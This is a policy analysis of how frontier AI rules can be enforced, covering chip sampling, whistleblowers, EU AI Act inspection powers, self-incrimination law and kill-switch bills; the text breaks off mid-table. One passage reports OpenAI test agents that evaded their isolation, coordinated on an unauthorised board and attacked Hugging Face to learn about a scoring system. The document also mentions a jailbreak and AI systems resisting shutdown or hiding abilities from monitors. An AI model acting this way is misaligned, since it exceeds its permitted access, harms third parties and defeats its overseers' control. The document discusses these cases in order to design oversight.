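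A check must also reveal what a chip did last month. If checks revealed only current activity and the authority carried them all out on one random day of the year, it would have at most about a 16% chance of detecting a 60-day training run, however many checks it made, because that is the chance that the run would be under way that day.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) introduced the sampling approach for AI chips to address this problem. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a compact fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a detailed record of the training. An inspector collects the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and checks that they match training the developer has declared. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, though the inspector may need some protected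 access to the developer's records to confirm the match. Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply of chips so that the inspector would know which ones to sample.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) described six approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that rely on people, such as interviews and whistleblowing. It found that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gave a more optimistic assessment because inspectors with physical access to data centres can often substitute for missing technology. An authority starting in late 2026 could therefore get more from customer records and human inspectors than from chip fingerprints, but it would need the legal power to enter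 the sites.

Random checks also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of lawful chips, 299 checks would flag about three of them even if nobody had broken the law. If 1% of chips were misused and the test flagged all of them, only about half of the flagged chips would have run unlicensed training. A flag alone would barely meet the civil standard of proof and fall far short of the criminal one, so the inspector would need a second, independent test before accusing anyone.

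### Employees who know what the chips are doing

Employees can often explain what meters and satellites cannot show, such as why a company started a training run and whether managers knew it needed a licence. According to CalMatters (2025), SB 53 gives special protection to staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. A storage engineer or data-centre technician who notices an undeclared run would probably fall outside that group.

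California's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this covers failures to comply with SB 53, because the act's duties are legally binding. This protection would have been little help to an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August, because the company probably had no duty under California law to report the incident.

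Clause 24 of ControlAI's draft is broader. It would require the Home Secretary to set up secure, anonymous channels to a law enforcement authority and make retaliation a crime. People who reported in good faith would receive immunity, provided they had taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches. However, the immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, and the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. It would probably cover an employee charged through the individual liability clause, which is also in Part 4, but perhaps not one charged directly with reckless development. The offences could also take effect before the whistleblowing regulations exist, because they would begin three months after the bill became law and the government would have six months to make the regulations.

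The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how much protecting whistleblowers might matter. If 50 people know about an illegal run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If good protection raised each person's chance to 5%, that figure would rise to about 92%. The true gain could be smaller, because colleagues share the same managers, worries and financial interest in the company, so their decisions are not independent. Some reports will also be mistaken or malicious, but investigators can check a report that names a data centre and a date against the supplier's records.

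### Training in another country

Most of these sources work poorly across borders. Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft applies to people who supply, control or otherwise make computing available in the United Kingdom. Clause 38 limits the offences to activities carried out in the United Kingdom, but counts an activity as carried out there if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. A London team that planned and managed a training run at a foreign data centre might therefore commit an offence, even though the data centre might have no duty to report the run to British officials.

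Those officials would then depend on British employees, payment records and cooperation from the country that hosts the chips. That country's government could share its chip registry or allow joint inspections, but it may regard the data as a commercial or military secret. Satellites can observe the site without permission, though they can't identify the model.

Australia's proposed duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. The parliamentary committee suggested that companies training abroad could meet some requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Control over market access gives Australia leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have customers there, but a foreign laboratory with no Australian business would have little to lose by ignoring the rules.

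## Inspection powers and their legal limits

A customer register may lead an authority to a data centre in its own country, but officials still have to find out what the chips were computing. They may need access to the developer's records, its staff or the model itself, and the law limits how they can get access to each.

### What each power can establish

The table lists the main powers, starting with the least intrusive.

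| Power | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for documents | What the developer wrote about its plans, tests and safeguards | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Interviews | Why staff made a decision and what they knew | Facts that staff conceal or never knew |
| Training and compute logs | The size and dates of a run, and who copied the weights | Chips outside the logging system, and what the model can do |
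| Queries to the model | How the model responds to the inspector's own tests | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Access to weights and internals | Whether further training reveals hidden abilities | How the company uses the model internally |
| Entry to premises | Whether the chips, staff and security match the company's account | Events before and after the visit |
| Resident inspectors | How the company behaves from day to day | Work at other sites |

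The most intrusive inspection power is not always the most useful. Chip logs can settle a dispute about whether a training run passed 10^25 FLOP, and access to the weights would add little. But the logs are nearly useless for determining whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so an inspector has to test the model.

An inspector can learn more about a model's abilities with access to its weights than by querying it alone. Suppose a model refuses all 300 of an inspector's requests for dangerous instructions. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have learned to refuse during training. An inspector with the weights can fine-tune a copy to stop refusing and repeat the requests. If the copy then gives usable instructions 120 times, and the fine-tuning data contained none, the original model already had the ability, and someone who stole the weights could bring it out in the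 same way.

The inspector also needs to know that the developer has shown the right model. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. If the code for the inspected copy matches the code for the copy customers use, the weights are the same, although the filters around them may differ.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant and moved them after about seven years, so that they do not become too close to the staff they watch. A resident inspector at an AI laboratory could notice an unplanned training run within days, but only with access to the logs, because an illegal run looks the same as a legal one to someone who can only observe the premises.

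### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

Inspection under the EU AI Act starts with requests for documents. *Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the technical records that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first. The scientific panel, independent experts who advise the Commission, can also ask it to send a request if the panel gives reasons. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. A developer may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible if they leave something out.

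The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to consult a board of national representatives before evaluating a model. The Office can then evaluate the model to check compliance, if the information obtained through document requests under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The text does not require officials to try a document request first when they are investigating systemic risk, so they can move quickly to testing if a model seems dangerous.

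Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, officials may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They may also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a dispute about a copyright policy would not justify a demand for the weights.

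The regulation also covers ways a developer could make access useless. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and volume for its queries. At ten attempts an hour, an inspector would need twelve and a half days to make the 3,000 attempts in the earlier filter example, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the inspector's work. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and adjust the filter to block little besides them.

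The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but the requirement could make it harder to choose experts, because many of the people best able to test frontier models gained their experience working with the companies that build them.

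Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request measures to reduce the risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer does not have to prove the model safe at this stage, so the Commission's ability to justify a remedy depends largely on the quality of its access.

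It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that a company keeps to itself. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so a laboratory with no product in the EU could argue that Articles 91 and 92 do not apply to it. A company that already sells one model there would have a weaker argument for keeping its next model exempt from inspection. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

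### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Another legal commentary, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests three days before that.)

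The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing the weights. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said not every developer had received these questions, because the Commission had been in close contact with some of them for months. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

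The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may have confused their recipients. Under the Act's rules on AI systems, a company can lawfully ignore a simple request, though it must not give a false answer. Article 91, which covers models, has no such category and requires the developer to supply the information. Mondaq therefore warns that a developer could face a fine for ignoring a request. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for not replying.

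By 11 October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but had not named them or announced a breach, according to Arab48. A month earlier, a Commission spokesman had reminded developers that the Commission could evaluate their models and in extreme cases recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There appears to be no public record of an Article 92 evaluation by early December. The replies are useful mainly because the Commission can later compare them with other evidence. If a company writes that only 30 people can copy its weights and a whistleblower produces a list of 200, the reply itself becomes evidence of a violation.

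### When European officials can enter an office

Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials enter a building or question an engineer. *The EU AI Act*, by the law firm Orrick, notes this gap and contrasts the Act with EU laws on digital markets and online services, which allow inspections and interviews.

An amendment in force since July 2026 partly fills the gap. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, AI Office inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. They can call on the national police if a company obstructs them. They can also order a company to preserve its data, which may matter more than entering its premises if logs are about to expire. These powers cover AI systems, meaning products, but not models as such. The AI Office supervises a product if the same company built both the product and the model inside it, or if the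 product is part of a very large online platform or search engine. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes exceptions, including AI for law enforcement and the courts.

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model that runs it, so inspectors could visit an OpenAI office in the EU to investigate ChatGPT and might find training records there. Article 75a limits the use of what they collect to the purposes of the AI Act. Those purposes include the Act's rules on models, so the Commission could try to use the records in a case about the model. OpenAI would probably object that the Commission had used a product inspection to avoid the limits of Articles 91 and 92.

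If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge must check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, but may not demand its case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision is lawful.

The Commission can inspect only premises in the EU. A laboratory with its researchers in San Francisco and its chips in Texas may have only lawyers and sales staff in Europe. The Commission can still demand remote access to the model and the records, but its inspectors cannot check in person that those records are complete.

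### Does Britain's October amendment allow inspections?

Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable powers, and the Commons business committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq.

The government tabled its own amendment to the bill on 19 October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece in the online magazine UnHerd, claimed that the amendment would give the government "very broad discretion to inspect AI companies" anywhere in the world. Ministers could also test companies' platforms and make developers test their models. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and so fall under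 the bill.

The claim plausibly describes what the clause might eventually allow, but it goes further than the government's announcement, which concerned AI cyber incidents and, as Telecompaper reported, left the details to secondary legislation. Ministers might use that legislation to authorise inspections, but officials could not inspect anyone until the rules existed. If the rules covered only cyber incidents, officials would also have no reason to examine a model simply because it was powerful, or because its developer had trained it without telling anyone.

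Even broad rules would be hard to enforce against a developer with no British premises. Elle Smith notes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose AI of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. The government could threaten to keep an uncooperative company out of the British market, but British businesses would then lose access to its models. She cites research finding that companies already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

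### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers. Audits suit questions that an auditor can settle from records, because one visit is enough to review the whole year's logs. With audits, the state also needs fewer inspectors of its own.

An annual audit is too slow for a danger that develops quickly. If a fault begins on a random day, the next audit is six months away on average, and a company can train and release a model in that time. Audits therefore work best when officials can also make unscheduled demands if an incident or complaint gives them a reason.

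Auditors also need a way to deal with refusal. If a developer hands over its safety documents but withholds the logs, the auditor can report that the audit was incomplete. But unless the law treats the refusal as a breach, an authority that has to prove bad conduct has a gap in its evidence, like the nine-day gap in the hypothetical prosecution.

### What developers have allowed by consent

The most revealing outside investigation so far depended on the developer's cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The following month, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages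 and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also examined why the agents broke in. They seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face's server logs could have shown the break-in, but to determine the motive, METR needed records of what the agents wrote while they worked. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may leave out things that influenced it. Even so, the apparent motive suggests a different remedy. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have stored them elsewhere, but agents that attack a company to learn about a scoring system could attack other targets for similarly indirect reasons.

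According to Mondaq, the agents' exchanges went unnoticed for several days, and the attack prompted Anthropic to check its own agents, which turned up comparable incidents. This is good evidence for giving outsiders access to internal records. It does little to show that a company's consent is enough, because OpenAI gave access after Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A company whose agents had done the same thing unnoticed would have had less reason to invite investigators.

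In September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier laboratories and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Embedded evaluators could function almost like resident inspectors if they could read logs and talk to staff without a manager present. But a pledge does not give regulators a legal right of access, and a company can withdraw it.

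The evaluators' value to an authority would also depend on their contracts. An evaluator who may not tell the regulator about an undeclared training run can only try to persuade the company to declare it. The contracts could also count against the evaluators if the European Commission later wanted to appoint them as independent experts. A statute could let evaluators report to the regulator despite any confidentiality clause, and require a company that dismisses an evaluator to explain publicly why.

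### American warrant rules for businesses

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In 1975, a federal safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector into the working area without a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that he could refuse.

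The required warrant is fairly easy to get. An agency can show a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a random selection from every company in an industry. It does not need evidence of a crime, or even of a breach at that site. A frontier AI authority could get warrants for its random chip checks this way, provided it followed its sampling plan and did not single out companies that had criticised it.

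Some industries do not get even this protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers asked Joseph Burger, who dismantled cars at a Brooklyn junkyard, for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They searched the yard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court allowed the search because junkyards were a closely regulated industry, but it set three conditions for such searches: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without a warrant must be necessary, and the statute must limit their time, place and scope well enough to replace a warrant.

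It is uncertain whether frontier AI would qualify as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. A government could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk. It could also cite *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case in which the Court used the example of nuclear power to explain why a dangerous new industry should not escape warrantless inspection just because its regulation was recent. The argument would be stronger if Congress passed a detailed licensing law, since most federal oversight of frontier models is now voluntary.

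*Patel* would also affect cloud companies. Los Angeles had required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this rule down because hoteliers could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced punishment. An American law that made cloud companies show officials their customer registers on demand could fail for the same reason. Congress could avoid the problem by letting companies challenge a demand before a judge and requiring them to preserve the records in the meantime. Most companies would probably comply without a hearing.

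Resident inspectors also raise a takings issue because they occupy private property for months or years. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But it distinguished this access from health and safety inspections that a government requires in return for a licence. A resident inspector would therefore be easier to defend as a condition of a licence than as a duty imposed on every registered developer, as long as the inspector's access was proportionate to the risk.

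### What people and companies can refuse to answer

A law that bans unlicensed training cannot always require people to report it. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), Miles Haynes faced prosecution for possessing an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. The registration requirement applied mostly to people who held such guns illegally, so registering would have meant confessing. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination gave Haynes a complete defence.

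An American law that required anyone conducting an unlicensed training run to report it would raise the same self-incrimination problem. Congress could avoid this by punishing the unlicensed run itself and having the chip supplier report it. Under a registration regime the problem largely disappears, because training is lawful and developers would not be admitting to a crime by filing a truthful notice.

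In practice, *Haynes* would protect few frontier developers, because American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the government demanded the records of two companies from their president, Randy Braswell, who argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The Court made him produce the records, though prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had produced them. A chief executive would therefore have to hand over training logs even if the logs were personally incriminating.

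European law gives companies somewhat more protection. The European Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemicals company, of fixing prices and sent it questions. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to answer factual questions and supply documents, even damaging ones, but did not have to give answers that would admit a breach the Commission had the burden of proving. For instance, the Commission could ask which meetings had taken place, but could not make the company admit that their purpose was to fix prices.

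The European Court of Human Rights limited the use of individuals' compelled answers in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996). Government inspectors were investigating a takeover by the brewer Guinness, and its former chief executive, Ernest Saunders, had to answer their questions or risk prison for contempt. Prosecutors later read his answers to the jury that convicted him, and the court found that this made his trial unfair. It distinguished his answers from material that exists whether or not the suspect cooperates, such as documents seized under a warrant. Model weights and stored logs seem to be material of that kind.

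| What the authority wants | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| A company's existing training logs | The company must produce them | The company must produce them |
| The number of chips in a run | The company must answer | The company must answer |
| A company's admission that it broke the law | The company has no privilege | The company may refuse, under *Orkem* |
| An engineer's own account, for use at her trial | She may refuse to answer | A court should normally exclude compelled answers, under *Saunders* |

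The British superintelligence bill could conflict with the last of these rules. If prosecutors tried to use answers that an engineer was compelled to give under the May draft's information powers, a court would probably exclude the answers from her trial. British workplace safety law already has a workable compromise. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, inspectors can require people to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them. An AI inspector with the same power could learn from an engineer where the logs were and then use the logs in court.

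### Trade secrets and the safety of the weights

Business secrecy seldom justifies refusing an inspector altogether, but it limits what the inspector may do with the information. Under the July regulation, the European Commission must protect business secrets, and a company that claims secrecy may have to justify the claim document by document. If the company fails to justify it, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. When one company's documents form part of a case against another, the Commission can allow only named outside lawyers and experts to see the unredacted versions.

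American law treats some secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemicals company objected to the government's use and disclosure of data the company had submitted to register pesticides. The Supreme Court held that if the government broke an explicit promise of confidentiality, this could amount to taking property, for which it must pay. A company had no such claim if it submitted data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. An AI law should therefore state in advance which findings will become public. For example, an authority could publish a model's failure rate but keep the training method secret.

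The weights need stronger protection than most secrets because they are easy to carry. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If an authority kept the weights of five leading models in one office, a thief could steal them all by breaking into one building. It would usually be safer for inspectors to test the model on the developer's own machines and take away only the results.

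That arrangement gives the developer more opportunity to watch the tests, slow them down or show the inspectors an altered model. Switching off the logs prevents some of this monitoring, and comparing hashes can detect different weights if an inspector can check how the developer calculates the hashes. An authority could also bring its own testing computer into the developer's building and wipe it before leaving.

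A developer can still withhold some evidence, even from a well-equipped authority. The clearest example is legal advice, though its protection varies. In EU competition cases, the protection covers communications with outside lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, and Orrick expects similar rules to apply elsewhere. An American laboratory might therefore be able to withhold its Brussels law firm's advice from the Commission but have to hand over a memo from its own lawyers in California. A developer also cannot hand over the results of a test it never ran, so inspectors need the power to run the test themselves or order the developer to run it.

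### How the burden changes the powers an authority needs

Suppose an authority wants ten days of access to the weights of a new model, and the developer offers only ordinary queries through its website. If the authority must prove a breach or a danger, it has to use a legal power to get the weights. It may have to show grounds, answer the company's objections and wait for a judge, and the company can release the model in the meantime. Such an authority needs the power to compel access before release, with penalties for refusal that apply whether or not it can prove the underlying danger.

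A licensing authority can require access as part of the application. If the developer refuses, it has failed to make its case, and the authority need not prove anything about the model. The *Orkem* rule would help the developer very little, since it protects against having to admit a breach that the authority must prove, and here the developer has the burden of proof.

This makes it easy for officials to ask for too much. A company that has invested $500 million in a finished model can hardly spend a year contesting a demand for every employee's messages. The European requirement that access suit the purpose of the evaluation would be a sensible limit for a licensing law too. Applicants should also have a quick way to challenge a demand without losing their place in the queue.

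Once a developer has its licence, the burden of proof usually returns to the authority if it wants to revoke that licence. The licence should therefore require continued access to logs, staff and new versions of the model. Refusing access would then breach the licence and be easy to prove. In the United States, accepting a licence can also weaken a company's objection to inspection. The Supreme Court reasoned in *United States v. Biswell* (1972) that a gun dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect the business.

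These conditions do not bind a developer that never applied for a licence. To search its data centre for evidence of a crime, American officials would normally need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. This means roughly a fair probability of finding evidence there, a lower standard than is needed to win a case. A flag from the earlier chip checks could well justify a warrant, even though it would be right only about half the time. The suppliers' reports in the other example would not be enough by themselves, because only 2 of the 102 were correct. To get a warrant, officials would probably need to add evidence specific to the site, such as an employee's account of the run or records showing that thousands of chips had worked together for weeks.

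## Stop orders, penalties and appeals

Even with a warrant, investigators may need weeks to establish what a training run is for, and officials may want to halt the run in the meantime. Such an early order rests on suspicion, so it will sometimes stop lawful work. The harm depends on how much evidence officials need before they act and how soon the developer can get the order lifted.

### Four ways to stop a developer

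The first row of the table uses the emergency directions in ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the British superintelligence bill. The other rows follow American law.

| Measure | What the authority needs | How long it lasts | How the developer can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order | A reasonable belief that a listed skill has reached, or is approaching, a dangerous level | Up to six months, renewable | Judicial review, because the draft provides no appeal |
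| Suspension of a licence before a hearing | Good grounds to suspect a breach, and an urgent public interest | Until a hearing, which must follow promptly | The hearing, then the courts |
| Revocation after a hearing | Proof that a breach is more likely than not | Permanently | The courts, which normally accept findings that substantial evidence supports |
| Preliminary injunction | A clear showing that it will probably win, and that waiting would cause irreparable harm | Usually until the case ends | A higher court |

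Under 5 U.S.C. § 558(c), an American agency that wants to take away a licence must first tell the holder in writing what it may have done wrong and give it a chance to comply. The agency can skip the warning if the breach was wilful or if public health, interest or safety requires it, and a frontier AI authority would often have a good argument that safety does. At a formal hearing, the agency has to prove its case because it is the party asking for the order. Under the same section, if a developer applies in time to renew a licence for continuing work, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides.

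An agency can sometimes suspend a licence before any hearing. In 1976, New York racing officials suspended John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. State law presumed that the trainer was to blame. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court let the state rely on the test and the presumption to suspend him before a hearing, but ruled against the state because its law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards. A prompt hearing can still be slow by the standards of AI development. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a suspended bank president who faced criminal charges, which is a month longer than a 60-day training run.

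To get an injunction, the authority must persuade a judge before the developer has to stop. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a federal labour agency seeking a preliminary injunction must pass the same test as anyone else, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. That test includes the hardship to each side and the public interest. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the developer, normally for up to 14 days with one extension. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a developer only by going to court.

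In the earlier example of chip checks, a flag was right about half the time. That might be enough to support a reasonable belief, and therefore an interim order. It would barely be enough to revoke a licence, and a judge would probably want the second test done before granting an injunction.

### Recalls under Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request, without a judge's approval, that a developer restrict or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine.

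Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has first raised a serious concern. A recall, the harshest remedy, only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article therefore requires less specific evidence for a recall than for risk reduction. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall, since EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

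The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case without proving that the model was dangerous. Any later dispute would be about whether the developer kept its commitments, which is easier to prove than danger.

Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction. The developer has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, but the restriction applies while the case continues. To suspend it, the developer has to show an arguable case and serious, irreparable harm. EU judges rarely count lost revenue as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival, so a large developer would struggle to show such harm. The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93.

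### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, but only if the company offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

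The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds require no damage, such as when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides an ability from monitors or pursues an unintended goal. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary might suspend some accounts instead of shutting down the whole system.

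The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination and no end date for an order. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. A company ordered to shut down might therefore wait a week and get no reasons. It could also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

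In an emergency, there is a good case for keeping the order in force during the appeal, because a system that resists shutdown could do more harm within a week. The design is weaker in letting an official win the appeal by not responding. Congress could keep the immediate shutdown but make the order lapse if the Secretary did not justify it within the five days.

The definition of an incident also excludes structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, yet OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have covered the breach. The government would have to argue that an attack on another company's servers was no longer part of the test.

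The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when the bill would otherwise lapse. Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, also supports requiring a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

### British proposals for a shutdown power

Before introducing the superintelligence bill in Britain, Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this as a last-resort power. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, rehearse emergencies and take precautions before restarting after an incident.

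Under an amendment described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the minister would have to give data-centre operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. A developer that rented its chips might have to rely on its supplier to go to court. Eleven MPs had supported the amendment by May, but the government had not endorsed it. It is unclear whether MPs voted on it.

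The draft superintelligence bill contains two stop powers. One, in clause 26, would let the Home Secretary issue a suspension notice on a reasonable belief that someone had broken the rules or was likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The notice would have to state its grounds and how long it lasts, but the clause sets no maximum period.

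An emergency direction under clause 29 does not require a breach. A developer that had taken every prescribed precaution could still receive one if its model became too good at hacking. In return, developers would get more protection than under clause 26, because the Home Secretary would have to disclose the evidence, consider less restrictive measures and give Parliament reasons for each renewal. Defying an order under either clause without a reasonable excuse could lead to two years in prison.

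The draft provides no right of appeal, so a developer would have to seek judicial review. The judge would ask whether the Home Secretary followed the law and could reasonably have held the belief, and the developer would have to show otherwise. If two careful teams disagreed about the model's hacking ability, the belief would probably be reasonable and the direction would stand.

### How the US government took two models offline

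On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the voluntary testing scheme. Section 3(c) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Section 5 preserves government departments' existing legal powers. The order therefore created no licensing requirement, but it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law to impose one.

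Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable was a public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards to stop people from using its hacking abilities. An unnamed person close to the company said Anthropic had tested it with the government beforehand and received approval to release it, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon, an Anthropic investor, then warned officials of a jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards.

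On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, according to the text in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

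In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick found the safeguards adequate for a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that both models were available again on 1 July.

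OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Published accounts mention no order or licence requirement, so OpenAI could apparently have refused, though it had just seen Anthropic lose access to its two best models.

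### What anyone had to prove

The letter of 12 June cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do.

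| Claim | Who made it | Evidence | Who saw the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
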